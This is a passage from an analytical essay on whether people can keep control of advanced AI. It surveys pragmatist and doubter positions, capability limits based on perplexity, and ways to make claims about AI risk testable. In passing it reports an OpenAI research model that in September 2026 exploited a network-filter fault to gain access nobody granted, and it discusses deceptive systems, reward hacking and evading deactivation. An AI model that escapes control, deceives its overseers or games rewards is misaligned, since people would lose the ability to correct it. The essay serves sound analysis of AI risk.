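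The same person can also produce very different numbers by different methods. Hinton has said that his own estimate is above 50% but that he quotes a lower figure to allow for less worried colleagues. The author with two figures attributes most of the rise in his adjusted estimate to a change in method rather than new evidence. The commenter who counts dystopias starts from about 50% because nothing like this has happened before, so that number mainly reflects ignorance.

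Nobody can check a p(doom) estimate, the probability someone gives that AI will cause human extinction, against a record of past cases. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about 70 of them, but AI will cause extinction once or not at all. A p(doom) figure is useful for learning how worried somebody is and whether that has changed, but it is very weak evidence of how worried anyone else should be.

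## What pragmatists and doubters claim about control

Pragmatists favour different measures for controlling AI, depending largely on how fast they expect it to change the world. Doubters think the dispute rests on an overestimate of what AI can do, or at least of what anyone can achieve with current methods of building it.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the main case that AI's effects will be slow. They mean "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, which allows for enormous change. Like the doubters, they think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. But they belong with the pragmatists because they think control takes continual work and expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

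They expect the effects to be slow because an invention has to pass through several stages before it changes much. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Early adopters then use the editor to make simple apps. People change their habits to suit the technology only later, perhaps by having software made for one person's needs. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around electricity.

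The lag is longest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test predictions partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Hospitals that have been through this will not trust the next model with patients on the basis of a benchmark alone. In a later post, "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor add that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects when a model crosses it.

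Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which matters more for the dispute about control. Capability is what a system can do if it gets the chance, and power is its ability to change its surroundings. A model that can fill in a bank transfer perfectly has no power over anyone's money until somebody connects it to an account. Pessimists tend to assume that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they hope alignment will make it well-meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power through ordinary safety engineering: giving a program only the permissions it needs, monitoring and auditing what it does, and installing circuit breakers that cut it off when it misbehaves.

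They also think that adoption filters out the worst systems. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner will switch it off and demand a better one long before anyone puts a machine like that in charge of a factory.

This argument works best if people give AI its power. A capable system might also take power, for example by breaking into the bank account. According to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), the OpenAI research model that got online in September 2026 used a fault in the network filters to gain access nobody had granted it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the monitoring system detected the access and staff ended the run. The paperclip example also doesn't cover a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception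 as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it is the problem engineers are most likely to fail to solve.

Slow adoption elsewhere also gives no protection against a system that escapes from the AI company that trained it. Hospitals may wait years to adopt a new model, but the company can start using it the same day, including to build its successor.

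Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, to bans. They would build it by strengthening defences outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but email providers and browsers can still block the fraud. They object to keeping advanced AI in a few hands because the knowledge is already widespread, and because those few would become single points of failure. OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a related point about prohibition in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), writing that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

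Whether resilience is a good policy depends on whether failures are survivable, so the two sides can't settle the policy question without settling some of the factual ones. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that the argument against drastic measures does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

The policy experts Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen base a similar position on uncertainty about AI's future rather than on the history of technology. According to Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, they think nobody can predict the next few years of AI well enough to write rules for them, and that courts, standards bodies and individual states should respond to specific harms as they appear.

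On the normal-technology view, organisations will take decades to trust AI with their most consequential work, even if models improve rapidly, and ordinary security will catch most misbehaving agents. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI system that reliably beat such people at either task would be evidence against this view. So would armies or power companies giving wide authority to systems with no track record, or an agent gaining lasting power that nobody had given it.

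Gradual economic effects would be weaker evidence that AI is a normal technology than they seem. *AI is not normal technology* objects to the jump from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is normal". This limited objection is sound, because an abnormal technology could also begin slowly.

### Limits that rise with safeguards

Other pragmatists expect AI to advance very fast but think people can stay in control, provided developers prove each set of safeguards before going further. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They present human control as a reason both to build AI and to restrain it. The limits would rise as safety improved, and developers would need adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

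Altman had already described the kind of proof he has in mind, a safety case, which is an explicit argument, supported by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes safety cases before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Older safety policies focused on the release of finished models, which is too late if the danger arises in the laboratory.

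A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Developers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the test text, and p₁ is the probability the model assigned in advance to the first token. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

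GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. An OpenAI model that scored about 0.76 began to resolve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose only from 37% to 47% over the whole period. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be, and thinks current methods of checking alignment will work less well by then. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

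The proposal so far describes how a limit would work, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he gave no initial limit or date. According to Infobae, Altman and Brockman's statement also doesn't name an arbiter or give the government a role.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's perplexity figures, but thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning has taught it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much perplexity leaves out. The capability score is Anthropic's version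 of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that developers could game the measure once a limit depended on it. They might also make up for weaker first-stage training with more reinforcement learning, which could make systems less safe because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unintended goals.

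Pachocki had conceded that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and he wanted limits to use other measurements as well. Kaplan's figures show that the limits would have to rely heavily on those other measurements. Kaplan's own list includes benchmarks for fully trained models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. These measures would be harder to evade than a limit based on a single number, but also harder for rival companies to agree on.

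If the staged approach is right, we should expect developers to sometimes fail their own reviews and wait. Safeguards that pass at one limit should need improvement at the next but rarely fail completely, and dangerous abilities should appear in tests before they cause a disaster. If a company crossed an agreed limit without the required proof, that would be evidence against the claim that developers will follow the approach. It would be worse for the approach if a system passed every review and then evaded its monitors, because that would show that the approach can fail even when everyone follows it.

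### Would competition defeat the safeguards?

Pessimists object that two companies can slow down together without either falling behind, but one that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the other. Each therefore has a reason to keep going whatever its rival does, even if both would prefer a slower race.

There is good evidence that the pressure is real. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September 2026, and ten days later Anthropic and OpenAI launched cheaper models. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Much of the speed-up came from AI itself. METR gathered its data from mid-August to late October, so Amodei made his appeal during the acceleration.

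The companies have nonetheless given something up. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape and admitted that this made it less competitive. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, which will make up part of the lost time. These sacrifices are small, and no company has yet held back for many months while a rival overtook it.

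Amodei replies that a careful company can lead others to adopt its practices. He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to inform the companies they turned down, and says that other companies then become much more interested in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this "race to the top" has some effect, but objects that it requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. If the industry's best safeguards are still inadequate, spreading them faster does not justify encouraging that race.

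The stronger reply is to bind every company to the same rules. Altman and Brockman want common standards so that companies do not fall behind by being careful. Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments before each new training run and perhaps a delay of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to improve its successor. A common rule would remove the reason to press on, as long as officials could detect violations and the rule covered every important rival.

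China is the obvious rival outside the reach of American law. Amodei says that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that much of the fear comes from misleading signs of Chinese progress, since evaluations consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. If she is right, American companies have some room to slow down, but the same fear will stop politicians from using it.

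Some pessimists would reject staged safeguards even without competition. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz says the companies' plan amounts to improving today's methods bit by bit and hoping for the best. He discusses Boaz Barak's more developed version, in which people use monitoring and trustworthy AI systems to stay ahead of untrustworthy ones. Even that version would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Pachocki and Kaplan are at least trying to work out how to do so.

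### Doubters who deny that the machines are intelligent

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think the debate about controlling AI takes the machines far too seriously. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing label for a jumble of different technologies, and that a chatbot produces synthetic text by stringing likely words together. They say readers supply the meaning, because people find it hard not to imagine a mind behind fluent language.

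Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller gave the underlying argument in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands talk through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. Then a bear attacks the person it is writing to, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has learned which words go together but has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from text alone.

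They put a similar plea to GPT-2, a model of the time, and its answers were useless. Today's chatbots handle it easily, and OpenAI's models have resolved mathematical problems that had no answers to copy. Bender and Hanna can say that success at a task does not amount to understanding, and they may be right. But people can expect Stockfish to win at chess without thinking that it understands the game. If success doesn't require understanding, the claim that machines lack understanding no longer predicts what they will be unable to do, which is what matters for control.

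In an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, a veteran of the computer industry argues against the idea of superintelligence. He says intelligence is like beauty, a judgement rather than a quantity, so "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. He adds that programs have been writing programs for decades, and that nearly every process of improvement levels off. His point about intelligence is a fair warning against using the word carelessly. But pessimists could restate their case without it by listing things a system can do, such as breaking into computers or deceiving a supervisor. And even if progress levels off, it could do so below human ability or far above it.

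This kind of doubt implies that AI systems will keep failing at tasks unlike anything in their training text, and that any goals they appear to have will turn out to be imitated from human stories. AI systems have already produced new mathematics, which counts against the first prediction. If agents resisted correction in many unrelated settings, including ones unlike any familiar story, that would count against the second.

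### Doubters who expect the method to stall

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun think language models are the wrong way to build intelligent machines, though neither objects to the idea of such machines. Marcus argues that these models perform well near their training examples but unreliably further away, and that more data widens the range where they are reliable but doesn't remove its limits.

LeCun has a short mathematical argument. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance e of taking the answer off course. If the errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

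P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right only about 37% of the time, and the chance falls quickly toward zero as answers get longer. The formula assumes that errors are never corrected. If a model checks its work and repairs 99% of its errors, the same answer is right 99% of the time. Models that reason step by step do check and repair their work, though not perfectly, so the formula describes a real weakness but doesn't set an upper limit on their accuracy.

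Others doubt that language models can produce new knowledge. The physicist David Deutsch, according to Cosmos Institute, thinks knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and others criticise them, whereas a language model only fills in gaps between things people have already written. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks language models are a step in the right direction but need something more. A University of Sydney article makes the narrower point that a finished model can't make itself smarter because its weights are frozen. That is true of a single model, but people who worry about self-improvement are usually thinking of a laboratory that uses each model to help build the next.

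These doubters have been half right so far. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports that all three leading laboratories were disappointed with their latest large training runs. OpenAI's own figures now support those reports. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. The doubters were right that pretraining was giving diminishing returns, but the models kept improving through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and in 2026 perplexity began to fall steeply again.

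Marcus or LeCun could reply that reasoning and reinforcement learning are the kind of addition they had called for. This reply has some merit, but it makes their prediction hard to test unless they say beforehand which additions would still count as the present method. If they do, the forecast is that systems built this way will level off before they can do long and unfamiliar tasks reliably and independently. Several more years of steady gains on such tasks would refute the forecast, while a long plateau despite much larger investment would support it.

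The self-described sceptic internetofbugs made claims that are easier to prove wrong. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, written in early 2026, he said there was no evidence that AI could improve itself without human direction, noting that a team of the best coding agents had just done a horrible job of writing a C compiler, a well-understood kind of program. He also said there would be clear evidence if AI began to get closer to improving itself. METR's estimate that AI help was behind much of Anthropic's acceleration is early evidence of that sort, but it doesn't prove him wrong about self-improvement, because people still direct the work.

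### Do warnings about control distract from present harms?

People who doubt that AI is capable can still think it harmful. Bender and Hanna object to AI largely because they think it does damage when institutions trust it with decisions it can't make well. In 2023, Marcus signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he asked the United States Senate for strict regulation. The author in Persuasion thinks AI can be dangerous and wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems.

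Many doubters also accuse the pessimists of drawing attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. internetofbugs cites the chatbot Grok, which in early 2026 was producing sexual images of real people without their consent. Interviewers covering the story invited the head of ControlAI, who, according to internetofbugs, did his best to turn the conversation to extinction. He adds that fear of superintelligence helps AI companies, because they can say that any restriction would let China build it first. In his view, it doesn't matter whether campaigners intend this. Morris, who thinks that critics underrate AI, also worries that stories of doom may crowd out more pressing criticisms.

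In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. The American polls of September 2026 are consistent with this, since misuse by humans was still the more common fear after weeks of news about extinction.

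So the charge is probably wrong about public worry. But people can add a new worry without giving up an old one, whereas parliamentary time, research budgets and interviews are limited, and an hour of interview spent on extinction can't be spent on Grok. A few headlines can't show how the warnings affect the use of this time and money. The evidence that they divert it consists mostly of anecdotes like the Grok interviews. Comparing what legislators and funders did before and after the warnings became prominent would give better evidence. Some measures, such as outside audits and the duty to report incidents, would serve both causes.

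### The four stances on the five questions

The table compares the four stances. "Divided" means that leading proponents of a stance give different answers, and "silent" means that their main arguments don't address the question. The optimists' answer on recovery also draws on *The Future is for Everyone*, in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, treats a balance of power as the foundation of safety. Doubters are silent most often, because someone who denies that AI will be capable of escaping has little reason to ask what would happen after an escape.

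| Question | Pessimists | Optimists | Pragmatists | Doubters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: will AI be able to do what escape takes? | Yes | Divided: many expect superintelligence, but Andreessen sees only a tool | Divided: yes for those who want staged limits; Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that capability will turn into power | No, or not with present methods |
| Pace: will safeguards keep up? | Not on the present course | Yes, because each version allows corrections to the next | Yes, on conditions: either adoption stays slow or developers wait for proof | Mostly silent |
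| Goals: will systems pursue ends nobody intended? | Yes, by default | Rarely, if developers train or design them well | Possibly, so developers must test for it | Divided: Bender and Hanna deny that there are any goals; Marcus expects unreliable behaviour |
| Detection: will people notice in time? | Divided: Yudkowsky expects hidden plans; Hinton and Bengio hope for useful warnings | Yes, because early failures will be small | Yes, if monitoring improves; Pachocki expects current methods to get worse | Mostly silent; internetofbugs expects clear evidence |
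| Recovery: can people stop failures and repair them? | Not once a superintelligence escapes | Yes, with other AI systems as a defence | Divided: Narayanan and Kapoor rely on it; those who want staged limits try to avoid needing it | Silent on escape; they want remedies for present harms |

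## How a claim about control can be turned into a test

The four stances answer the five questions about control differently, but there may be no way to find out which answers are right. Alex Chalmers, in an essay for Cosmos Institute, says that most AI debates are not really about evidence. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the evidence fits more than one conclusion, and people fill the gap with philosophy, political intuition or loyalty to their own side. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) similarly trace the dispute over whether AI will transform society at all to beliefs about how technology develops over the long run and how far ahead it makes sense to predict. They also report Hinton's remark that optimists and pessimists differ in mood rather than in technical opinion, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". Even if he meant it seriously and his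 mood explains his belief, the belief can still be tested against evidence.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

The study by Koçak and colleagues, the source of the outlines of LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments, gives a reason to be more hopeful about evidence. It covers almost every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models also labelled each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value judgement. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral).

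The models then compared the optimistic arguments about existential risk with the pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 remaining pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other. For these pairs, the models looked for conflicting premises and picked out the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share expected from how often speakers use it | Share of root disagreements |
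|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition (the remainder) | about 5% | about 4% |

Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about what would be good. The method can detect disagreements about values. When Koçak and colleagues applied it to the debate about AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were over value judgements.

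For LeCun and Yampolskiy, the models found three root disagreements:

- whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace (a forecast)
- whether a large number of good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable (a causal claim)
- whether people's record of finding countermeasures applies to risks that allow no recovery (which the models labelled a fact).

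Four other disagreements would disappear if the two men agreed on the forecast. The "fact" label is doubtful because no historical record can show whether a pattern among survivable dangers also holds for unsurvivable ones.

The percentages describe one podcast, whose guests tend to argue about science and technology, so they may not hold for politicians or campaigners. They also depend on language models' judgements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but models also identified which premises clashed and which clashes were roots. Speakers leave values unsaid more often than other premises, so the models had to infer many of them.

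A dispute about forecasts may also take a long time to settle. "AI will escape human control by 2100" is a forecast, but waiting until 2100 to check it would defeat the purpose of asking. Chalmers can be right that present evidence doesn't decide the matter even if Koçak and colleagues are right that the two sides mostly disagree about how the world works. Evidence can help the two sides if they can find earlier events to which they give different probabilities.

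### From a slogan to a question with an answer

Turning a claim into a test takes six steps.

1. State the claim and a rival claim that somebody actually holds.
2. Choose an observable event that is more likely if one claim is true than if the other is.
3. Fix the threshold, the date and the judge.
4. Ask each side for its probability of the event.
5. Wait, and record what happens.
6. Change your opinion by the amount the probabilities require.

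The slogan "we won't be able to get rid of a rogue AI" becomes a claim about recovery if it means that people will be unable to remove a capable AI system that has copied itself to outside computers. The rival claim is that ordinary security work will remove it. A suitable test might be whether, before 1 January 2030, a copy of an AI system runs for 30 days in a row on computers whose owners never agreed to host it, while its developer is trying to remove it. A panel of three security researchers could judge the result, with each side choosing one and both approving the third.

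Many questions fail at the third step. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI systems in different domains showing instrumental convergence. The question concerns a central pessimistic premise, but the typical member of each group said that neither answer would change their estimate of the danger. One forecaster thought such examples would be easy to produce and would not change their mind much. Another said the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

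A probability also may not show how much the person giving it knows, since 50% may reflect strong evidence on both sides or, as with some p(doom) figures, ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't.

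### How far an answer should move an opinion

The amount by which an observation should change an opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if one claim is true than if its rival is. Call the claims A and B and the observation E. Bayes's rule says

odds of A against B after E = odds before E × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

where P(E | A) is the probability of E if A is true.

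In this invented example, people who believe that nobody will be able to remove an escaped system (claim A) give the 30-day event a probability of 60%. People who believe that security teams will be able to (claim B) give it 15%. A reader who considers the two claims equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1.

If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4, so the reader's odds become 4 to 1, or an 80% probability for A. If the deadline passes without it, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47, and the probability of A falls to 32%. The reader's view would shift more if the event happened than if it didn't, because the event would surprise believers in B more than its absence would surprise believers in A.

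A second reader, who started at 10% for A, would be at about 31% after the event. The two readers would still disagree, but each would have multiplied their odds by four. If both sides had given the event a 60% chance, neither reader should change their estimate, however frightening the event was. This is one reason alarming news about AI can get heavy coverage without settling any argument.

The rule also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Two independent observations, each with a ratio of 4, together multiply the odds by 16. But if two laboratories test the same model and find the same quirk, the second result adds much less than the first, and ten newspaper reports of one incident add almost nothing to the original record.

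Bayes's rule tells an onlooker how to choose between claims. To grade the forecasters themselves, researchers often use the Brier score, which for a single yes/no question is

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the invented example, if the event happens, the 60% forecast scores 0.16 and the 15% forecast scores about 0.72. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.36 and about 0.02.

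The score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, but a worse score of 0.40 by exaggerating to 100%. Researchers average scores over many questions because a good forecaster can be unlucky on any one of them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, on a public leaderboard as of October 2025, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) averaged 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101. Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer questions of similar difficulty, because anyone can score well on easy questions.

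### Two months of looking for the right questions

The most thorough attempt to find such questions for AI risk took place in April and May 2023, with results published in March 2024. Rosenberg and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. They recruited 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics". The concerned participants were specialists in AI or AI safety, many recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The sceptics' median forecast gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, so most of them were not sceptical about AI's future capability.

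Over eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and held regular one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

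Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how they would rate the long-term risk if it happened. From these answers, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how each person would have to rate that risk if the event did not happen.

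| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
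| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a median and may come from a different person, so the rows don't always add up.)

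The first question in the table is whether the independent evaluator METR, or a similar body, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models have all three abilities. This question reduced the disagreement between the groups the most. It is similar to the questions about capability and recovery in this dispute, and a "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold.

Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to close only about 5% of the gap. They illustrate this with two participants, under the aliases Yael and Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and 0.2%. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, so they would be further apart. If it did not, Yael would drop to 19.4%, so they would move closer together only in that case. Their forecasts imply likelihood ratios for a "yes" of about 1.5 for Yael and 1.1 for Blake (calculated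 here), far below the 4 in the invented example. Each of them thought that METR might well find these abilities whether or not AI would eventually cause a catastrophe.

The question that mattered most to each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Sceptics would listen to superforecasters, and concerned participants to alignment researchers. If three of the five named researchers became much less worried, the median concerned estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Deferring to experts is reasonable, but a question like this leaves open what evidence would change the experts' minds.

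Participants agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants trusted such arguments more and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

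These results partly fit the views of Chalmers and of Koçak and colleagues. The groups disagreed about when AI would become powerful, what goals it would have and how society would respond, none of which is a conflict of values. But no question that would be answered by 2030 accounted for much of the gap, and some of the rest came from beliefs about which kinds of evidence to trust. With 22 participants, most of the differences between questions could be due to chance, though the evaluator question still ranked near the top when the researchers allowed for this. Participants also didn't say how they would respond to several surprises at once, which might change their views much more than any single event.

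### How good were the forecasters?

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about the sceptics' distrust of long arguments. One suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory because they were predicting a break with precedent. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the group's case. He wrote that if an argument fails to persuade clever people selected for their forecasting record, it probably isn't strong enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future.

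His point depends on how well that record carries over to AI. The sceptics had come from a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that question would be about 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

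Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters' caution about AI was not just caution about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither beat a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

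The researchers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to trust. They found no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how much danger they expected by 2100. This may change as more questions get answers in 2030, but for now nobody can claim that the better forecasters agree with them about extinction.

The Olympiad result is still evidence against the assumption that AI will advance slowly, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of progress over the superforecasters'. It is much weaker evidence about control, because someone can expect both early gold medals and a reliable off-switch.

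### Weak systems and convenient explanations

The systems available for testing are weaker than the ones in dispute. Yudkowsky expects safeguards to work on weak systems whether or not they would work on a strong one, so he would give success on a weak system a likelihood ratio near 1.

Testing whether a safeguard still works on the next generation of models would be more informative than another test of a single model. Developers could try a safeguard designed for one model, without adjusting it, on a much more capable successor, then repeat this over several generations. Yudkowsky's expectation of surprises would look less plausible if the safeguard usually kept working, and LeCun's confidence in gradual correction would look less plausible if each jump in capability made it fail. Neither result would prove what happens with a superintelligence, but both sides could say in advance which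 result they expected.

Either side can also explain away bad news. Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study did this in advance, when asked how they would react if an evaluator found that AI could copy itself and evade deactivation. One sceptic said that the abilities might be very weak and that the discovery would lead people to strengthen their defences. Some concerned participants said they would become less worried, because finding the abilities by 2030 would show that evaluators were doing their job. These are sensible points, and people who state them beforehand can include them in their probabilities, but someone who thinks of them only after losing a bet is protecting a belief from the evidence.

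Evidence of good behaviour is just as easy to dismiss, because a dangerous system that was waiting for an opportunity to act would behave as well as a safe one. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this a more practical concern.

There is a limit to how far anyone can take this reasoning. An observation cannot support a stance if its opposite would have supported it too. This follows from the mathematics of probability:

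P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E)

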